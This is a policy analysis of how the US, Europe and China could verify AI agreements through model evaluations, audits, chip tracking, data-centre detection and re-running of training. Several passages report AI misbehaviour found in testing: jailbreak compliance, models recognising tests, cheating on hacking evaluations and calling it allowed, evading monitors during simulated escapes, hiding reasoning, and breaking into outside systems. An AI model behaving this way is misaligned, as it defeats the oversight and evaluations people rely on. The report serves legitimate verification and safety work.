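| A downloaded model, or an account with the public service | What the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail | Published test results, labels on AI-generated content, safeguards in a release | Not needed for a download; a developer can close an account |
| A confidential copy before release | The same, while the developer can still delay | A threshold above which the weights stay private | The developer's, and in practice the government's |
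| Internal records and staff | Which tests the developer ran, what it did about the results, how its own AI agents behaved | Testing before every release, incident reports, security rules | The developer's and the government's |
| The strongest unreleased systems | How far the developer is ahead of what it sells | Limits on capability or on automated AI research | The developer's and the government's, with the most resistance |

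A tester who distrusts the developer is better off using a downloaded copy of the model, because the developer cannot change that copy or see the test questions. If the tester uses an account on the developer's service, the developer receives every question and could learn from them what Europeans worry about.

Foreign testers with accounts can still get early access to an open-weight model if its developer delays releasing the weights. According to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the testing centre CAISI, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Z.ai held back the weights for a time, so anyone with an account could test the model before it could be downloaded. If China required such a delay for every powerful open-weight model, foreign testers would get some access before the release became irreversible, without needing approval from Chinese officials.

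Chinese law makes records and interviews harder to obtain. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. An engineer in China would want written permission from the central government before discussing a training run with a foreign auditor.

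Testers can examine an unreleased system only if they know it exists. A developer could let them study one model thoroughly and never mention another, so evidence of the second model would have to come from other sources, such as the chips and electricity it used.

### Foreign tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published the most detailed government tests of Chinese models. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models used for comparison.

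Weak safeguards were also a problem outside China. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, which blocked none of them. In the same test, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, an American model, failed to block 96 percent of them.

Later tests include those in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested Chinese models alone and with CAISI.

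| Model | Tested | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release | NIST |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | NIST |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | Similar at hacking to closed models four to seven months older | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Behind the leading closed American models at hacking | AISI, with CAISI |

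The two estimates for V4 Pro differ partly because CAISI combined several skills while the British testers looked only at hacking. The hacking figure is more useful to a European government because it is roughly how long defenders have between a new ability appearing in a closed model and the same ability appearing in one that anyone can download. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

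None of these tests was designed to check a Chinese promise, but some of the results bear on one that DeepSeek made in 2024, to have experts attack its models before release. The 94 percent figure does not prove that DeepSeek broke this promise, since a company can find a weakness and release the model anyway. But if DeepSeek did keep it, users gained little protection from it.

### Getting two laboratories to agree

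The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The wider network of institutes, which does not include China, has also run joint exercises, from which its members have learned more about the difficulty of measurement than about the models.

In one exercise, led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and its agreement with human reviewers also varied. A Chinese laboratory testing in Mandarin and a European one testing in English could therefore honestly reach different results on the same model.

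In July 2025 the network turned to testing AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, focusing more on how to run such tests than on the scores. The participants were still working on common practice when they met in Seoul a year later, according to AISI, so even friendly institutes have not settled on one method.

Two laboratories can get different results from the same test by chance alone. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 10 percent of the time, and each laboratory tries it 50 times. One could easily report 6 percent and the other 14 percent. Their results would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before either could confidently rule out chance. With 1,000 attempts each, a difference of less than 3 points would be enough. An agreement that penalises a developer when a repeated test differs from the published one should therefore set the number of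 attempts before deciding how large a difference to allow.

It should also fix the amount of computing power agents can use. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed which tasks agents could complete and how fast frontier models appeared to improve.

### When the tester is a rival

Chinese officials have some grounds for calling American tests political. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk. CAISI also measured how widely people used DeepSeek's models and how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives, neither of which helps determine whether a terrorist could use a model to cause harm.

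CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which suggests that it was not only trying to embarrass the company. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

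A government is more likely to introduce bias when choosing tests than when calculating scores. It might test foreign models for weak safeguards and domestic ones for speed, or pick the comparison model after seeing the scores. Two governments could prevent most of this by agreeing on a protocol before either sees the results. The protocol would specify the tasks, languages, number of attempts, computing power and form of the report. Each government would then apply it to the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, and publish everything.

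Some test questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish. Each side could instead publish a digital fingerprint of its questions before testing, so that a trusted third party could later confirm that nobody had changed them to make the results look better.

Chinese institutes can test American models as well. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory examined Chinese and American models for seven kinds of danger and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. If CAISI and the laboratory ran the same test on the same model files, any political distortion in their results would be much easier to find.

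A neutral tester could help with confidential models, because nobody else can repeat the tests. Singapore is the most obvious candidate, since its institute has led joint exercises and both American and Chinese companies attend its meetings. But it belongs to a network founded in the United States, and few governments, large or small, have enough weapons experts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and argues that they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. A tester acceptable to both China and the United States would also need to be independent of both governments, including financially.

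Technology might reduce how much the parties have to trust the tester. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without revealing it. In principle, a tester could question a model without seeing the model itself or revealing the questions to its developer. This isn't necessary for open-weight models, which laboratories can test for themselves. If several laboratories that distrust each other get the same result, that is better evidence than a certificate from a neutral tester.

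### What a good score leaves open

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once. Showing that the ability is absent is harder, because a failure may only mean that the testers asked badly or stopped too soon. If a model fails a task 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. A criminal who downloaded the model and tried 1,000 times might then succeed about 60 times.

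Models become harder to test as they improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not set a limit without writing harder ones. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful in AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

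Models may also behave differently during a test. In May 2026 AISI found that frontier models were getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than the company believes. A dishonest developer could exploit this by training a model to look harmless whenever it recognises a test.

Cheating can make scores too high. In July the UK's AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations. When asked afterwards, the models often described the cheating as allowed. Researchers therefore need to read records of what a model did as well as its score, and an agreement should require developers to keep those records.

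Anyone can change an open-weight model after it has been tested. The British institute examined protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data, and found that this worked well as a safeguard but that further training could undo it. A promise that an open-weight model will refuse dangerous requests is therefore worth little. A better promise would be that the model cannot help with a dangerous task even after its safeguards are gone and a tester has spent an agreed sum on retraining it. Foreign laboratories could check this without permission, though the check would only cover retraining up to that sum.

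### What METR found at Anthropic

METR faced difficulties even though Anthropic had asked for outside scrutiny and is in the same country. A foreign auditor in China would face all the same difficulties, along with political ones.

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".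 They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

In the same month, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But even with much more access, METR concluded only that it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. A snap-back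 clause needs a definite finding, so the parties would need to agree beforehand who decides when experts are unsure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to keep it from helping other developers. A Chinese developer would have the same reason to censor a report for Europeans, who would then have little means of checking the auditor's conclusions.

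A willing developer can also be wrong about its own records. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting records for METR found a fourth in August, among records the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. Reading those 9.2 million at a minute each would take one person about 85 working years. Foreign inspectors would therefore also need an AI model to do most of the reading, and would have to decide whose model to trust.

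The fourth incident is a good argument for audits because it came to light through an outsider's request for records, even though the outsider did not find it.

### Could anyone do this in China?

The lightest audits need fairly little access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Competing companies have also accepted the same auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but no Chinese company, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

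METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than testing each model at release. That seems right for the most serious commitments, because a powerful model can cause harm inside a company for months before its release. Regular assessments would also be harder for China to accept, since auditors would need continuing access to its companies.

It would be more realistic for Chinese evaluators to work inside Chinese companies, following a protocol agreed with their foreign counterparts. The two sides would exchange conclusions and a list of the evidence they had examined. Foreign governments would have good reason to doubt an evaluator that answers to the Chinese state, but they could test its reliability. Before a company published a model's weights, the evaluator would file its confidential results with a third party. Foreign laboratories would then test the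 published model and compare results. If the evaluator's results matched theirs several times, including some that embarrassed the company, it would deserve more trust on models that stay private, though it might still lie about the most important one.

### Records that reveal less

Audits of AI agents often rely on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works. A second AI model reads this reasoning and the agent's actions, and warns people if something looks wrong. Investigators can also read the reasoning after an incident to find out whether the agent made a mistake or knowingly broke a rule.

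This evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that models increasingly solved hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and were better at controlling what their reasoning showed when testers asked them to. When told to break out of weak simulated confinement, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method could yet fully replace visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes had come faster than they expected.

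Ordinary progress may be enough to cause this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improved a model's ability to reason without writing. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could make it better at controlling what it wrote. The paper predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A Chinese developer could therefore hand over complete and honest records in 2028 that reveal less than the same kind of records would have in 2026.

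Governments could at least follow the trend together. Testers can measure both abilities in an open-weight model, so American, European and Chinese laboratories could publish the two results for each major release. Governments would then learn if records were losing their value as evidence before any of them had agreed to limits that depended on those records.

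## Checking chips, data centres and training runs

Most research on verifying AI agreements concentrates on compute, because training a large model will still take a building full of chips even if the model's written reasoning becomes worthless as evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for this focus: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and the size of a run can be expressed as a number. Algorithms and data are much easier to hide.

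### What a large run needs

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. The run therefore takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 European households.

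The same arithmetic applies to other limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds from several proposed agreements.

| Operations | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | Training ban in MIRI's draft treaty |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Presumption of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | The example above |
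| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | Training bans in two other proposals |

A low limit covers more models but is much harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, so a run that broke MIRI's limit could take place in a data centre too small for satellites to detect reliably.

### Why thresholds weaken

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, the developer in the example will need only 4,000 chips in three years. If it also trains for a year instead of 90 days, it will need about 1,000.

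Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, but if the method scales up, 32 sites with 1,000 chips each could replace one conspicuous data centre.

A limit on training also misses much of what happens afterwards. A developer can improve a finished model with a little more training, or let it use more compute on each answer. It can also run thousands of copies to do AI research, and "Pacing the Frontier" calls for the ability to slow that research down. An agreement about the pace of AI would therefore also have to cover how companies use their chips after training.

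*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), concludes that no agreement could keep a given AI ability out of reach forever. Verification could still let governments watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before others catch up.

### Eight ways to check

| Method | What it can detect | Whose consent it needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
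|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy data | Large data centres | Nobody's for satellites; the grid company's for electricity records | In use |
| Chip sales records | Who owns most chips | Nobody's for public data; sellers' for the rest | In use, with large gaps |
| Declared inventories with inspection | Chips missing from declared sites | The host government's and the owner's | Technically ready |
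| Chip location checks | Chips that have left their permitted region | The chip designer's and the owner's | Feasible soon |
| Monitoring of network traffic | Undeclared work on declared chips | The host government's and the owner's | Small pilots |
| Secure hardware | Which program or model a chip ran | The chip designer's and the owner's | Works on a small scale, but not against a hostile state |
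| Partial re-running | False accounts of declared training | The developer's, which must keep records | Prototypes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | The host government's, to protect staff | Ready wherever the law allows it |

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and grouped the most promising verification methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could eventually detect any large violation by itself. The researchers left out satellites because a determined state could hide a building from them.

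A violator will look for the weakest point in the system, so even perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if nobody is looking for undeclared ones.

### Finding the data centres

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s need cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a fairly small building. The equipment for 1,000 could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit for satellite detection rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

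Electricity records can reveal a data centre's large, steady load, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar loads. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm. The Chinese state owns the country's main grid companies, so foreigners would need its help to get reliable records.

Sales records cover more chips but are less useful for locating them. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, thirty times as many as the example run needs.

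The American rule of 16 November should fill part of this gap. It requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. But the rule enforces export controls, and the American government does not have to share what it learns with Europe or China.

### Counting the chips

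Under a system of declared inventories, each side would list its large data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would compare the list with what they found. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If the owner of the 32,000 chips had secretly moved 1,000 of them, an inspector who looked for 100 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

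*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a review for MIRI, argues that physical access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet. That is encouraging for governments that want an agreement soon, but physical access is what Chinese and American security agencies would most dislike granting.

AMC Insights (2026), from a disarmament centre at Uppsala University, proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. The chemical inspectors still work largely by rules from 1997, whereas AI inspectors would have to revise theirs every 6 to 24 months. The AI inspectorate would also need to keep its experts longer than the chemical inspectorate, which limits staff to seven years.

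Location checks could reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip that does not reply might be in China or might be unplugged. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system, with a few dozen servers, would cost under $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that the checks would produce useful leads about smuggling but have serious shortcomings, and that inspectors would have to follow up the leads.

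### Finding out what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to work out whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Software can already distinguish training from other work with about 95 percent accuracy when the owner cooperates, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to fool it.

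*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal for checking training runs themselves. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and developers would keep enough records to show how the training had produced each snapshot. Governments would also track the chip supply so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. The scheme would not affect consumer devices, and it aimed to keep models and data confidential.

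Partial re-running builds on this idea. A verifier picks a stretch of training at random, re-runs it from the starting snapshot with the same data and code, and checks whether the result matches the snapshot at the end. The two will not match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for commercial customers, which therefore allows differences up to a fixed tolerance.

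If a developer had falsified a tenth of the example run, repeating 2 percent of the run in 20 random pieces would detect it 88 percent of the time. This would still occupy about 640 chips for 90 days, and both sides would have to trust those chips. A developer might also invent records that pass the check, so Baker and colleagues want further tests to catch forgeries.

Re-running the declared work shows whether it was real, but the developer might also have done work it didn't declare. Power meters can help detect this. If a data centre used enough electricity for three training runs but its owner declared only two, the owner would need to explain the difference.

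Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips or between a data centre and the outside world, give more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway for copying a data centre's external traffic, which is easier to tap because it all passes through one point. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

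In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya explains how taps could work between rivals:

1. The taps record what goes in and out of the chips and give the verifier only digital fingerprints of the data.
2. The owner keeps the data itself.
3. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a sealed computer on site.
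4. That computer re-runs the work and releases only the answer the parties agreed on, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

Cankaya wants monitoring equipment that engineers could fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the chips and ideally less than 1 percent. The example cluster's chips cost about $1 billion at $30,000 each, so the target is less than $100 million, and ideally less than $10 million. Nobody has yet built the system at that scale.

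Secure hardware would do the checking inside the chip. Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement that they loaded a particular program and that nobody altered it. If the chip were trustworthy, this would be the most precise evidence available. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that current secure hardware does not suit the largest models and gives limited protection against physical attacks.

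Fixing this would be slow and expensive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and four more years for enough data centres to have them. If chip companies started now, the meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Asking the people who work there

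Hundreds of people help to build a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding data-centre builders and technicians. Any of these people might notice a secret project, and interviewing them requires no new technology.

Baker and colleagues suggest rewards and anonymous channels for employees who report violations, and regular meetings between staff and verifiers. If everyone attends these meetings, an employee who reports something does not stand out. In China, though, an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret training run could face prosecution under the counter-espionage law. The Chinese government would have to create a legal exception for answering inspectors' questions, and engineers would have to trust it. A violator could also share the secret with only a few loyal people, which becomes easier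 as AI takes over more of the work.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. But other governments may find the agencies' claims hard to verify. A European government might hesitate to cut off cooperation with China based on an American intelligence report it could not examine.

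### What the trials have reached

Trials of the technical methods began only recently and are still tiny. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes another trial, which uses 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a start-up, builds the verification equipment, and the institute tries to defeat it without showing Lucid the test plan. The trial covers claims about where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. The partners will publish the results even if the equipment fails.

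One of Lucid's targets is to estimate compute from power use to within 10 percent. That would be a good result for a first trial, but 10 percent of the example cluster is 3,200 chips, enough to train a model at the AI Act's threshold in 90 days. Lucid says that it is not building "a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the mathematical methods were well ahead of the work on installing taps and securing the computers used for re-running.

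The most detailed plan for a complete system is in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Simple monitoring devices in data centres would send their records to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. The aim is to show that one side is keeping the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. The Oxford team found the plan workable even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but was much less hopeful about rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

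If the United States and China agreed to limit training next month, they would have to rely on satellites, chip records, inspectors and interviews. Those methods could support a limit on very large data centres, but they could not show which model an unfamiliar data centre was training unless the owner opened its records.

### Secret sites and Chinese chips

Critics of a training limit can point out that a state has far more ways to hide a data centre than a company does. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the example run. They think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

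Combining several imperfect methods would make a secret data centre harder to hide. A state that built one underground would avoid detection by satellite but would need more builders, any of whom might reveal it. It would also have to get the chips without leaving a record. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks of chips only once, at the start of the agreement. An imperfect search may be enough if the temptation to cheat is small, but probably not if one secret training run could win a race between the parties.

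China's own chips are a bigger problem for Western governments. Nvidia can add a location check to its own products, but it can't add one to Huawei's. Tracking chips from the factory works because few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Chinese chip factories would also have to admit inspectors for this tracking to cover the chips they make.

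American export controls both help and hinder verification. They limit how many advanced chips China has, which makes a large secret training run harder, but they also push China to build a supply chain that foreigners cannot see into. Ansari warns that the time when a verification system could rely on a few manufacturers may end before the necessary hardware is ready. Governments that hope for an agreement on training should therefore ask early for access to Chinese factories' production records, even if they expect to be refused. Taps and power meters have the advantage that they can work with chips from any maker.

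### Back doors and secrets

Chinese officials already suspect that American chips could spy on them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. American agencies would be just as suspicious of a Chinese device in an American data centre.

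Baker and colleagues propose simple devices with published designs and no internet connection. Both sides would inspect the devices and take some apart at random. Cankaya goes further and assumes that neither side will ever trust the other's chips, so each would supply its own processors to do the same calculation. A mismatch between the results would show that something was wrong.

These precautions are much more convincing for a device that only monitors. Some researchers also want chips that slow down or stop unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. Ansari considers remote shutdown politically speculative because few states would accept it, and an agreement with China should leave it out. If China broke the agreement, other governments could still withdraw any benefits they had promised in return.

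Companies worry more about their weights and training methods. Under Cankaya's design, that information never leaves the building, and the sealed computer might release only a "yes" or "no". The locations of data centres are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Military computing is the hardest to verify. Neither government is likely to let a rival's inspectors near it, but an exempt site with 32,000 chips could carry out the whole example run. The parties could instead cap exempt sites' electricity use and measure it from outside the fence. That would protect the secrets inside, but it would also allow some training that nobody could check.

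Even honest sites will produce false alarms. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it ran 5 million checks a day with an error rate of one in a million, inspectors would find about five unexplained mismatches daily. The parties would have to agree beforehand which mismatches require a repeat test, which require a visit, and who decides whether the cause was a fault or cheating.

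Most of this equipment could be tested without an agreement with China. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that the American testing centre CAISI help lead a consortium on verification technology. The EU could use this technology sooner, to check the compute figures that developers report under the AI Act. The AI Office could ask a few developers to prove their figures with power records and a partial re-run on a European computer. Chinese engineers could watch and try to cheat the system.
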